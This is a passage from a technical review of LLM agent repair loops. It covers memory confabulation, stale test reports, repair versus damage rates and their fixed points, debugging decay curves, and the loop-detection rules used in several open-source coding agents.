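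Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks without ever naming the object the task was about. In one task, it had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote about a tomato and a microwave in all 14 reflections, even though the game restated the task at the start of every trial. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it.

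A false explanation of this kind can persist because it is in the prompt both when the agent acts and when it explains its next failure. The new reflection therefore tends to resemble the old one. The game's only feedback is that the agent failed, which is consistent with almost any explanation.

Tasks with a higher RRR took more trials to solve, with a correlation of 0.81. This alone does not show that the notes did harm, because a hard task produces more reflections, and each new one has more earlier ones to resemble. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial that had taken seven and eight trials with its notes. It had not solved the other 14 after ten trials, and the researchers concluded that these were too hard for the model.

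That conclusion is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about the original runs. Its results table lists those 14 tasks as originally solved in 2 to 14 trials but also counts them as unsolved. If the agent did solve them, they were within the model's ability. The direct evidence that memory caused the failures comes from the other two tasks.

To fix this, Dixit and colleagues replaced the open-ended diagnosis with facts that software extracted from the log, such as which actions had produced the response "Nothing happens". The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The new prompt also put the task description directly above the list of failures, which may explain part of the change. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it did without memory.

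### Records that are lost or out of date

A note can be accurate but omit the detail the agent needs for its next attempt. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) describes a system that turns life insurance contracts into ontologies, machine-readable descriptions of concepts and their relations. One program checked the resulting file's syntax and another checked its logical consistency. A bug-fixing agent then edited the file until it passed, for up to 1,000 cycles.

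After each failed cycle, the system erased the agent's exact edits and commands to save space in the context, and the model wrote a plain-text summary of its attempts as a replacement. These summaries did little to break the agent's loops. Some errors took up to about 50 cycles to fix, and in other cases the agent was still making no progress when the researchers stopped the run by hand.

In the logs, the agent kept rereading a few lines around the one named in the error message, although the cause, such as a missing full stop, could be dozens of lines earlier. At other times it added commas, semicolons or repeated statements to the end of a block. A summary such as "tried correcting the punctuation near line 120" would not help much, because it does not identify which corrections failed.

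Even so, the experiment does not establish that the lost history caused the loops. Talukder and colleagues did not test a version that kept the history, and they ran each configuration only once, with a mid-sized model of about 30 billion parameters. The agent might have kept fixating on the reported line even with its full history.

Keeping every record is also risky, because each repair makes the earlier error messages obsolete, yet they may stay in the prompt with no sign that they describe an older program. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) demonstrates the effect of these outdated messages with HumanEval/89, a task in which the program must encrypt a word by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, so "hi" should become "lm". The starting program moved each letter 12 places, which turns "hi" into "tu".

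A test run on this program produced a failure report. Changing the 12 to a 4 made the program pass all the tests. The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-7B the corrected program with the old failure report, as if the report described the current code. The model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but it described the wrong program. The model could have noticed this by working through an example, since a shift of 4 does turn "hi" into "lm". Gao and colleagues do not explain why the model chose 12. If the report listed the old program's outputs, which implied a shift of 12, the model may have followed that pattern.

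If the reports always lag one version behind, the loop could also return a broken program. After the model restores the shift of 12, the next report describes the program with the shift of 4 and shows that every test passes. The loop could then stop and return the version with the shift of 12.

Gao and colleagues made the same comparison on 27 tasks, with five runs per task, each starting from a correct program. Qwen2.5-14B broke the program in 4 of 135 runs when given a current report, 34 when given an old one, and 17 when given neutral text of the same length. Some of the damage therefore came from the model's tendency to edit when given a long prompt, rather than from the false evidence in the old report.

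One proposed fix is to store a fingerprint of the program with each test result and rerun the tests if the fingerprint does not match the current version. By design, this would have blocked every harmful revision based on an old report. But in 576 runs on bugs from real software projects, the check did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed correctly. The agents completed so few that the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

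### Feedback that looks the same for every failure

Even a complete and current record of past attempts helps little if every attempt ends with the same message. *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues, 2026) reports this with much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had to add checkpointing to 16 scientific programs so that each could save its progress and resume after a crash. The verifier interrupted a run, restarted it and compared the final output with that of the original program. Each attempt had a limit of ten rounds.

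The agents succeeded in 41 of the 48 combinations of program and model. Six of the seven failures involved three programs that spread their essential data over several modules. For these programs, the verifier usually reported only the final symptom, such as a wrong output, and not which piece of data was missing. The agent would guess at a cause and change the code, but the next message did little to narrow down the possible causes.

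Suppose a program has 64 variables that might matter, and the checkpoint leaves out one that the program needs. An agent that adds one variable per round, and learns only whether the final output is right, will need about 32 rounds on average. If two variables are missing, the output will still be wrong after the agent adds one of them, so the agent may undo that correct change and try it again later. If the feedback included the name of a missing variable, the agent could fix one per round.

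Nguyen and colleagues based their diagnosis on the agents' transcripts and did not vary the feedback. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, did so in a much simpler setting. Two small models planned up to four commands at a time in short text adventures, with at most four calls to the model per game. When a plan contained an invalid command, the model received one of four kinds of feedback. The numbers of games won, out of 50, were:

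| Feedback on the invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Its position and text | 18 | 9 |
| Its position and text, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands, and the format made little difference. With the original error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight produced no more wins on a subset of 15 games. In these runs the models always chose their most likely output, and each retry prompt centred on the latest rejected plan. Some of the loops may therefore have repeated the same plans, as memoryless loops do, although Ray and Goyal do not report how often this happened.

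In a short game, a list of valid commands may well include the winning move, so it gives the agent more than a description of the failure. A compiler or test suite can seldom list the valid repairs. The result still fits Verma's finding that test output added nothing for small models, since expected and actual values show that a program is wrong without indicating what to write instead.

Feedback can help an agent recover even when it isn't based on the failure the agent is trying to fix. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) examined models that write programs to control robots. Feedback compiled from the failed run raised the recovery rate by 18.1 percentage points over blind resampling. Feedback from a different failed run of the same task raised it by only 2.3 points less, so much of the benefit may have come from general advice about the task. Such advice can also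 mislead, as in a task that required the robot to grip a nut by its rim. The standard advice after a failed grasp was to grip the centre, and recovery fell.

### What stronger models change

Anchoring seems to do less harm in stronger models, though it is not much weaker. In Verma's experiment, all three model sizes anchored on the failed program about equally strongly, but the loss of accuracy shrank with size, and the largest model did about as well with the failed program as without it. Across six configurations from two model families, the loss closely tracked how often the model's first attempt was right, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma suggests that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so staying close to it does less harm. The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the tournament problems are consistent with this.

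A test on real bugs found no sign that seeing a failed attempt harms the next one. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5.4-mini retry 181 of its failed repairs, each from the original code. It fixed 29.8% in a plain retry, 39% when given the transcript of the failed attempt, and 37% when given a lesson it had written from that transcript. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the results rule out more than a small harm. Fewer retries ended without any edit when the model had the transcript or the lesson, which may account for part of the gain. The lesson showed no advantage over the transcript, though it required an extra model call.

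Memory confabulation also varies by model. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the 16 frozen tasks with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, which removed the most obvious error in the notes. But the notes still weren't useful. The agent solved only two of the tasks, and the average RRR was still 0.53. In one task, the model entered planning text in the style of its notes as a game command, and it kept doing so for nine trials.

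Stale evidence may become more harmful as models improve, at least over part of the range. When given old failure reports, Qwen2.5-7B broke correct programs in 12 of 135 runs, compared with 34 for the 14B model. The larger model no longer restored the bug in HumanEval/89, but it broke programs in more of the other tasks, possibly because a model that responds more readily to evidence also responds more readily to false evidence. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Gao and colleagues did not run this test on frontier models.

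A more capable model still cannot recover an edit history that the software has deleted, or tell from a message such as "wrong output" which variable is missing. It can look for the information itself, for instance by adding diagnostic output to the program, but the checkpointing experiment shows that even frontier models do not always do this. One unsuccessful attempt by Sonnet 4.6 used 115 million tokens. Opus 4.7 succeeded on one of the three hardest programs only after it stopped choosing which data to save and saved everything that the modules exposed, without identifying what had been missing.

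## What each further round is worth

The first few revisions usually bring most of a repair loop's gains. The value of another round depends on its repair rate and its damage rate. The repair rate, α, is the probability that a round turns an incorrect candidate into a correct one. The damage rate, β, is the probability that it turns a correct candidate into an incorrect one.

### The balance between repair and damage

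Suppose a loop works on a large pool of problems and revises every candidate in every round. Let Q(t) be the share of candidates that are correct after t rounds. In the next round, a fraction 1 − β of the correct candidates stay correct, and a fraction α of the incorrect ones become correct. Adding the two groups gives:

Q(t+1) = Q(t)(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))α

Subtracting Q(t) from both sides gives the value of the round, which is the repairs minus the damage:

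Q(t+1) − Q(t) = (1 − Q(t))α − Q(t)β

The two terms cancel when Q(t) = α/(α + β). At this fixed point, individual candidates still change, but as many break as recover. Another round helps on average when Q(t) is below this value and does harm when it is above.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the fixed point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Over three rounds, a pool that starts 50% correct rises to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, while one that starts 90% correct falls to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%. In the second pool, the first round repairs 3 candidates in every 100 and breaks 9, because the pool starts with nine times as many correct candidates as incorrect ones. In both pools, each round multiplies the distance to 75% by 1 − α − β = 0.6.

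Starting accuracy affects how long the pool takes to settle, but not the accuracy it settles at. If β is zero and α is not, its accuracy climbs towards 100%. A loop that stops as soon as a reliable test suite passes has a β of zero, because it never revises a correct candidate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recurrence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks. They measured both rates in one round of asking the question again, then used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, and when a perfect verifier kept correct answers from being changed, accuracy climbed towards 100%. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, and only the verifier test used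 outside feedback.

### Measured rates

Two of Zhang's results show how much starting accuracy matters. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% but spoiled only 5.4%. Revision raised the 8B model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered the 70B model's by 1.1. The 8B model started at 17%, far below its fixed point of 65%, while the 70B model started at 89%, slightly above its fixed point of 87%.

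Wang-Lin and colleagues ran loops without tests or history, and these did much more damage. In runs that began with correct programs, Qwen2.5-7B had a damage rate of 0.424 and a repair rate of 0.041 when it made one search-and-replace edit per round and always chose its most likely output. Those rates would leave about 9% of programs correct in the long run. They report 16 pairs of rates, one for each combination of two models, two edit formats, two decoding methods and two kinds of starting program. The repair rate exceeded the damage rate in only one pair (0.101 against 0.073), by less than two standard errors.

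The rates were lower when the model sampled its output. For Gemini's whole-file rewrites of correct programs, the damage rate fell from 0.165 to 0.015. The sampled runs did not stop at the first repeat, so their averages probably include many late rounds in which little changed. The lower rates therefore do not mean that sampling made each edit safer.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured repair and damage rates in eight settings, mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In an ordinary loop on school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B repaired 42.3% of wrong solutions in the first round and damaged 2.0% of correct ones. When the researchers altered the problem statement given to the model for its repairs, as a stress test, it repaired 32.0% and damaged 78.6%.

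| Source and setting | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | Correct at start | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 0.350 | 0.191 | 17% | 65% |
| Zhang: Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 0.350 | 0.054 | 89% | 87% |
| Wang-Lin and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole-file rewrites | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0% | 58% |
| Wang-Lin and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, search-and-replace edits | 0.041 | 0.424 | 100% | 9% |
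| Wu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary loop | 0.423 | 0.020 | 74% | 95% |
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem statements | 0.320 | 0.786 | 70% | 29% |

Newer models can introduce far fewer errors when they revise their answers, though the direct evidence is thin. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second pass at classifying astronomical observations. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors and made none of its correct answers wrong, while GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning corrected some errors and introduced others. The sample was only a few dozen cases, so the true rate at which Opus makes correct answers wrong may not be zero.

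Strong models still break working code during long programming tasks. *SWE-CI* (2026) followed agents through many rounds of maintaining a codebase and counted a regression whenever a change made a passing test fail. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. A single regression anywhere in a long task counts against the model, so even a small damage rate per round would produce a poor score.

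The damage rate also depends on how regressions are counted. *Does Fixing Break Security?* reports regressions in about a quarter of transitions, counting one whenever a check that passed for any resource later fails for any resource. If a configuration defines two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, this rule can count a regression even though the check was already failing for the other bucket. The share of transitions with a regression drops to 5.2% under a stricter rule, which requires a check to go from passing everywhere it applies to failing everywhere. The stricter rule misses real damage when only one of the two buckets loses its encryption.

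### A loop that rose and then collapsed

Wu and colleagues also followed one loop round by round on 300 school mathematics problems. They limited the first drafts to 256 tokens, and 45% were correct. After two rounds of repair, 87% were correct. From the third round on, the researchers altered numbers or conditions in the problem given to the repairing model, but not in the verifier's copy. By the sixth round, 12% of the solutions were correct.

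In one example of this mismatch, from a separate run, the original problem describes a charge that applies every 10 minutes. The first solution correctly divides 150 minutes by 10 and gets $75, but only four of the verifier's eight votes accept it. The repairing model then receives a version that says "every 17 minutes" and competently changes the answer to $40. The verifier, which is the same small model, accepts this wrong answer with six of eight votes.

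This was a deliberate stress test on small models, so it does not show that an ordinary loop will collapse after two rounds. A real agent could face a similar problem if a summary of the task dropped a condition or misquoted a number. The design also partly explains the early rise, since a draft that runs out of space has an obvious fault for the next round to fix.

As a control, Wu and colleagues drew independent solutions with the same budget, and the accuracy of these solutions stayed between 47% and 85%. They attribute the collapse to repeatedly rewriting the same candidate. The control supports that explanation only if the independent attempts also worked from the altered statements. Otherwise, the false information alone could explain the difference. Either way, an independent attempt does not carry over errors from the previous one.

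Their other results show that first-round rates can predict later rates poorly. In the ordinary loop, α = 0.423 and β = 0.020 imply that accuracy should rise from 74% to about 94% after five rounds, but it reached only 87.5%. With altered statements from the first round, the first-round rates imply an accuracy of about 29%, but it fell to 11.6%.

In the altered setting, a solution made to fit the wrong problem probably no longer looks faulty to the model repairing it, so the repair rate falls even if the damage rate stays the same. In the ordinary loop, the first round may have repaired the easiest mistakes.

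Measurements by Wang-Lin and colleagues also point to such differences. With search-and-replace edits, Qwen2.5-7B repaired incorrect programs at a rate of 0.041 in runs that started from a correct program, but only 0.004 in runs that started from an incorrect one. A fault the model has just introduced may be easier to reverse than one in a contestant's original program, and a single α averages over both kinds.

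### The debugging decay curve

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to the declining value of later attempts. They gave 18 models the 164 problems of HumanEval, with one initial attempt and up to five rounds of debugging, and modelled the effectiveness of each attempt as exponential decay:

E(t) = E₀ · exp(−λt)

Here t is the debugging attempt number, E₀ is the share of problems solved by the initial attempt, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which is about every 0.6 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B (λ = 1.11) and every 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

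The paper describes E(t) as a normalised measure of each attempt's own contribution. The published numbers fit best if E(t) is the share of still-unsolved problems that the attempt solves. On that reading, the fitted curve for CodeGemma 7B implies that 65.9% of problems are solved after all six attempts, compared with an actual figure of 66.5%. If E(t) were a share of all problems, the total would be about 84%.

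The exponential fits 13 of the 18 models very well, with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. It fits one more model well, and it fits Code Llama 7B, Llama 2 7B and an early version of GPT-4 poorly. That version of GPT-4 had only 16 unsolved problems after its first attempt, so a few repairs could change the shape of its curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything in about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

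Even a very good fit means less than it seems to, because each curve has at most six points and the first isn't comparable with the rest. It measures how well the model writes a program for an average problem, while every later point measures how well it fixes programs for problems it has already failed. Some decay rates are also uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the text gives a λ of 0.330, but the results table gives 0.474.

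### Hard leftovers produce the same curve

The success rate among unsolved problems can fall even if the model's ability never changes. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 0.6 chance of success at every attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.05 chance. The first attempt solves 32.5% of the problems, including 60% of the easy ones but only 5% of the hard ones, so hard problems make up 70% of those left. The second attempt solves 21.3% of the remaining problems, and the third solves 13.3% of those still unsolved.

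| Attempt | Hard problems in the remaining pool | Success rate | Exponential curve with λ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 85% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 93% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 99% | 5.7% | 3.8% |

The exponential curve fits these success rates over six attempts with an R² of about 0.99. By Adnan and Kuhn's standard, that is an excellent fit to a decline in debugging ability, even though debugging ability has not declined.

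The two explanations have different implications for long runs. In the mixed pool, the success rate levels off at 5%, so the twentieth attempt still solves about one in 20 of the remaining problems. Under the exponential curve, that attempt solves about one in 10,000. Six attempts are too few to show which explanation is right.

Real failures differ in how hard they are to repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the actual error from a failed test run. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names and about 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave the wrong answer. As the first two kinds are repaired, wrong answers become a larger share of the remaining failures, and the average repair rate falls.

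*SWE-CI* suggests that something similar happens in long maintenance tasks. Regressions became more frequent but smaller in later rounds, and the paper conjectures that agents meet the easy requirements first, then resort to trial and error on the difficult ones. If so, the repair rate falls and the damage rate rises in the same rounds, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Loops that keep gaining

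A loop can still be working when its returns are declining. In Arimbur's experiment, each model had up to four repair rounds after its first attempt, and the loop stopped as soon as the tests passed. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, where Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.8% to 93.8%. Some of these gains came from easy repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did poorly at first partly because its reasoning text interfered with the software that extracted the program.

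Across the seven models, 229 first attempts on HumanEval failed. The first repair round fixed 34% of them. The second fixed 14% of those still unsolved, the third 12% of the remainder, and the fourth 3.5% of what was left after that. Solved problems left the loop, so the results don't measure how often these models would have damaged a correct program.

*Asuka-Bench* (2026) gives agents three rounds to build web applications from incomplete requests. After each round, another model tests the application in a browser and writes feedback as a user might. The second round typically added about 25 percentage points to the share of tasks passed, and the third added another 7 to 13. GLM-5 fixed 61.8% of its failing tasks in the second round and 44.7% in the third, while Seed-2.0-Pro fixed about 35% in each.

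Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 89.4% of the tasks after three rounds and 100% by the eighth, when the researchers let it continue, so the tasks it had failed at round three were within its ability. Feedback in this benchmark supplies details that the original request left out, so some of the gain comes from new information. New information cannot explain all of it, because Sonnet passed only 68.1% when given the full specification but only one round.

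*Asuka-Bench* takes the steady rise in its scores as evidence that the feedback caused no regressions, but the scores are cumulative and cannot fall if a task keeps its credit once it has passed. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, a measure of this kind hid a small decline. The best pass rate reached so far rose from 73% to 83% over five repair rounds, but the pass rate of the current configurations fell from a peak of 83.4% in the fourth round to 82.6% in the fifth. The models in that study date from 2024.

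The current version's score can still improve in most rounds. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) had teams of agents build software from scratch over three rounds, with a report of unmet requirements after each. Of the 600 steps from one round to the next, 82.0% raised the score, and 94.7% of the 300 runs ended higher than they began. In one exception, a team using DeepSeek v4 Pro fixed profile editing in a messaging application but broke user search, friend requests and message sending. Its score dropped from 80.9 to 66.0.

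Repair without strong outside feedback can also keep helping after the first round, depending on the model. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), two small models corrected their own reasoning for up to three rounds, and each revision replaced the last. The first round brought most of the improvement. Qwen3-4B continued to improve through the third round, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and then declined slightly. A rule that accepted only revisions with a higher estimated score brought no gains after the first round.

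A search with a dependable checker can be worth continuing even when each round is very unlikely to succeed. If a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the loop stops when it finds one, and each round has probability α of succeeding, then the chance of success within t rounds is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. With α = 0.001, that is 63% after 1,000 rounds. But α drops to zero once a deterministic loop without memory repeats a failed candidate, because from then on it only cycles through candidates that have already failed.

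### Hard problems or a stuck loop

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* reports that self-guided repair stalled after about two passes. The models tested included GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every prompt included a failing test. The paper attributes the stagnation to the loop itself, arguing that the unresolved problems were not harder and that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle.

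The flat curve alone can't establish this, because the curve would also flatten if only hard problems were left. More reasoning did not raise the success rate, but that is also weak evidence, because most of the models used up their token budget on reasoning before they wrote any code.

A better test is to give the same model a fresh attempt at each problem still unsolved after several rounds. In the mixed pool above, a fresh attempt would solve 8.8% of the problems left after three attempts, the same share as the loop's fourth attempt. If every problem had instead started with a 32.5% chance of being solved and the loop had deteriorated, a fresh attempt would solve 32.5% of the remaining problems, while the loop's fourth attempt would still solve 8.8%.

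Arimbur's comparison with independent attempts comes close to this test. On HumanEval, five independent attempts by Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the problems, while the repair loop solved 76.8%. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% either way. Most of the problems these loops left unsolved were therefore probably hard for the models. All seven models in the repair experiment failed on two of them, HumanEval/132 and HumanEval/145.

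The comparison is imperfect because the independent attempts used random sampling and the repair loops did not. Each repair prompt also contained only the latest program and its error, so a loop that returned to an earlier program would have kept repeating the same cycle. In one run, Llama 4 Maverick produced a wrong answer, then a program with an undefined name, then two more wrong answers, and finally a program that did not finish in time. Adnan and Kuhn found that clearing the history partway through raised final accuracy for most models, which also suggests that some of the remaining failures come from stuck loops.

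*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested inherited damage more directly. Its agents work through a series of changing requirements, building on their own earlier code in each round. Of the 21,234 rounds that failed under this setup, 57.0% were solvable when the agent started from a correct version of the preceding work, so the inherited code seems to have caused those failures. Because each round adds new requirements, the figure does not apply directly to a loop that keeps retrying one fixed task.

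Replacing the model can show that a task is possible, but not why the first model failed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop that checks the web addresses in a model's answer and asks for corrections. With GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the addresses in the final answers were dead, compared with 0.6% with GPT-5.1 in the same loop. This gap could simply reflect a difference in ability. Stronger evidence of a stuck loop is that GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses the checker had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds.

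## Detecting that a run has stopped making progress

Software could easily have caught GPT-5-nano's repeated proposals of rejected web addresses by comparing each new address with a list of the earlier ones. Most stagnation is harder to recognise. A detector has to classify a run before it finishes, and it can miss a stalled run or stop one that would have succeeded. Its false-positive rate is the percentage of runs flagged as failing among those that would have succeeded.

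### Exact repeats

The signal that takes the least computation to detect is a repeated hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes and different texts almost never do, so a loop can quickly check a new candidate against all earlier ones. One match proves that the loop is cycling if the loop is deterministic and has no memory, but is only a warning otherwise.

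Coding agents spend many steps reading files and running commands without changing the candidate, so their detectors usually compare actions and observations rather than candidates. The open-source agent Crush has a simple detector of this kind in *loop_detection.go*. It computes one hash per step from every tool the model used, along with each tool's input and output, and reports a loop if the same hash appears more than five times in the last ten steps.

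This rule catches a command that keeps failing with the same message. It misses an agent that alternates between two steps, because each hash appears exactly five times in ten. It also misses repeated test runs if their output includes the time they took, because each run has a different hash.

Legitimate repetition can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. An agent waiting for a slow job may rightly check its status 20 times. It looks stuck if the job only reports "running", but a rising percentage makes the observations differ and prevents the alarm. The developers of PraisonAI, an agent framework, advise raising the thresholds or switching off the polling detector in such cases. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported a false alarm that stopped an agent while it was playing a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Crossing a room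 in a game can take many identical key presses.

### The rules in three working agents

The coding agent OpenHands checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns. It counts a run as stuck if the same action produces the same observation four times, the same action produces an error three times, the agent sends three messages in a row without progress, two steps alternate for six cycles, or errors about an overfull context repeat. The detector is on by default and can halt the run.

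When OpenHands compares actions, it ignores identifiers and usage figures but includes the agent's written thought, along with the tool and its input. An agent that runs the same command but words its reason differently each time therefore doesn't count as repeating itself. Language models reword things easily, so this rule could hide real loops.

OpenClaw, another open-source agent, allows many more repeats. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, it checks the last 30 tool calls, warns after 10 repeats, blocks after 20, and has a final cut-off at 30. Repeating a call with the same inputs is enough for a warning, but a block also requires identical results. For shell commands, the comparison ignores the running time, process number and working directory, so a changing running time would not hide a loop as it does in Crush.

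This detector is off by default because OpenClaw's developers think the strongest models rarely need it, though they offer no measurements to support that. A narrower check is on by default. When the context overflows and the software compresses it, the check aborts the run if the agent's next three calls are identical and have identical results. Compression can erase the agent's memory of its failed attempts, so this is a sensible time to look for repeats.

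Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has loop detection on by default and no limit on the number of turns in a session. Its source code (Google, 2025) has three checks. The first counts repeated tool calls. The second splits the model's output into equal chunks and reports a loop when the same chunk recurs often enough at short intervals. This check pauses inside code blocks, where repetition is normal. The third periodically asks a language model whether the conversation is stuck in a loop.

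*Module loop_guard* documents a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's. The first alarm adds a message telling the model to take a step back, and only a second one stops the run, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. According to the same page, Gemini CLI compares only the tool's name and inputs. If so, polling would trigger an alarm even when the results change.

### Near repeats

An exact comparison of tool calls misses a loop if the calls vary in trivial ways. For example, the paths `.` and `./` refer to the same folder, and some tools accept several names for the same argument. *vtcode-core 0.98.2*, part of the coding agent VT Code, converts such variants to a standard form before comparing them.

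Software can do the same with candidates by parsing each program and ignoring its layout, comments and variable names. This would catch the renaming back and forth that Peitek and colleagues saw in GPT-5.1's rewrites. It would not match two programs that do the same thing with different structures. Removing more detail, as in the skeletons that Gurkan and colleagues counted, catches more loops but also causes false alarms. For instance, the fix in Gao and colleagues' letter-shifting task changes only one number, so a check that compares only structure would mistake the fixed program for a repeat.

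With a similarity score, nobody has to choose which details to ignore. Software can compare the texts directly, or have a model convert each step into a list of numbers and measure the angle between the lists. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a sign of a loop, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. This check might have caught the ontology agent that kept adding commas and semicolons near the same line. It could also stop an agent that is correctly making the same edit in 30 files, so a threshold like 0.95 is hard to trust until someone has tested it on successful runs of the same agent.

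Another approach uses only the order of the steps, not their content. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces a run to transitions between a few states and flags the run if its cycle rate is too high. On runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, a strict threshold caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of the runs it flagged did fail.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the runs failed. The paper reports a precision of 85.9% and a "lift" of 1.02 for its full monitor. If lift has its usual meaning, precision divided by the overall failure rate, about 84% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise. The looser threshold would have flagged roughly seven in ten of the successful runs. The false-positive rate is therefore a better guide than precision to how often the monitor will flag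 runs that would have succeeded.

### Test results and the best score

A detector should record which tests each candidate passes, not only how many, because test results depend on what the code does rather than how it is written. If the median loop alternates between its sorted and averaging versions, the same two sets of results recur even if the model rewrites the function each time.

Two candidates with the same test results can differ greatly. An agent may split a long function into parts before fixing it, and no test result changes until it makes the fix. With a verifier that reports only pass or fail, comparing test results would count all failing candidates as repeats of one another.

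The detector measures stagnation directly by counting the rounds since the best score so far, bₜ, last rose. The loop should also record the current candidate's score, because bₜ does not show whether the current candidate is getting worse.

In long software tasks, both signals can come late. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed runs of 40 to 100 steps, on tasks that the agent solved about half the time. It estimated where each run lost its chance of success by repeatedly continuing the run from intermediate points. The median loss point was 28% of the way through, and four runs reached theirs within the first five steps. In 40 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared at some point after the first edit. The other seven failed silently, usually by submitting a patch that did not solve the problem, so counting failed tests or errors during the run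 would not have caught them.

### How long to wait

Suppose each step of a healthy run has a chance p of improving the best score, whatever happened before. The chance of k misses in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2, this is 5.5% for 13 misses and 4.4% for 14, so a detector that accepts a 5% risk should wait for 14. In general, the number of misses must satisfy:

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

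| Chance of a useful step | Misses for a risk below 5% | Misses for a risk below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 104 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 528 |

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single wait for an improvement. A run that needs ten improvements has ten such waits, so with a limit of 14 misses it has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the limit to 24 misses reduces that chance to below 5%.

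The probability that a run is stuck after 14 misses also depends on how common stuck runs are, so a 4.4% chance of 14 misses doesn't mean that the run is 95.6% certain to be stuck. If 10% of runs are stuck at the start of the wait and the rest have p = 0.2, 14 misses raise the probability that a run is stuck to 72%. If half are stuck at the start, the probability rises to 96%.

The larger problem is that p is unknown and changes during a run. With the repair rates that Arimbur measured, the formula gives a limit of 8 misses for the first round (34%) and 24 for the third (12%). Anyone with logs of earlier runs can avoid the formula by measuring the longest gap between improvements in each successful run and setting the limit so that 95% of these gaps are shorter. This method also doesn't assume that steps are independent.

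A detector can act on exact repeats much sooner than on a flat score, because they are stronger evidence that a run is stuck. A healthy run often goes four steps without improving its score, but unless it is polling, it has little reason to run the same command four times and get the same output. OpenHands can therefore use limits of three and four.

### Widening the search after a calculated number of failures

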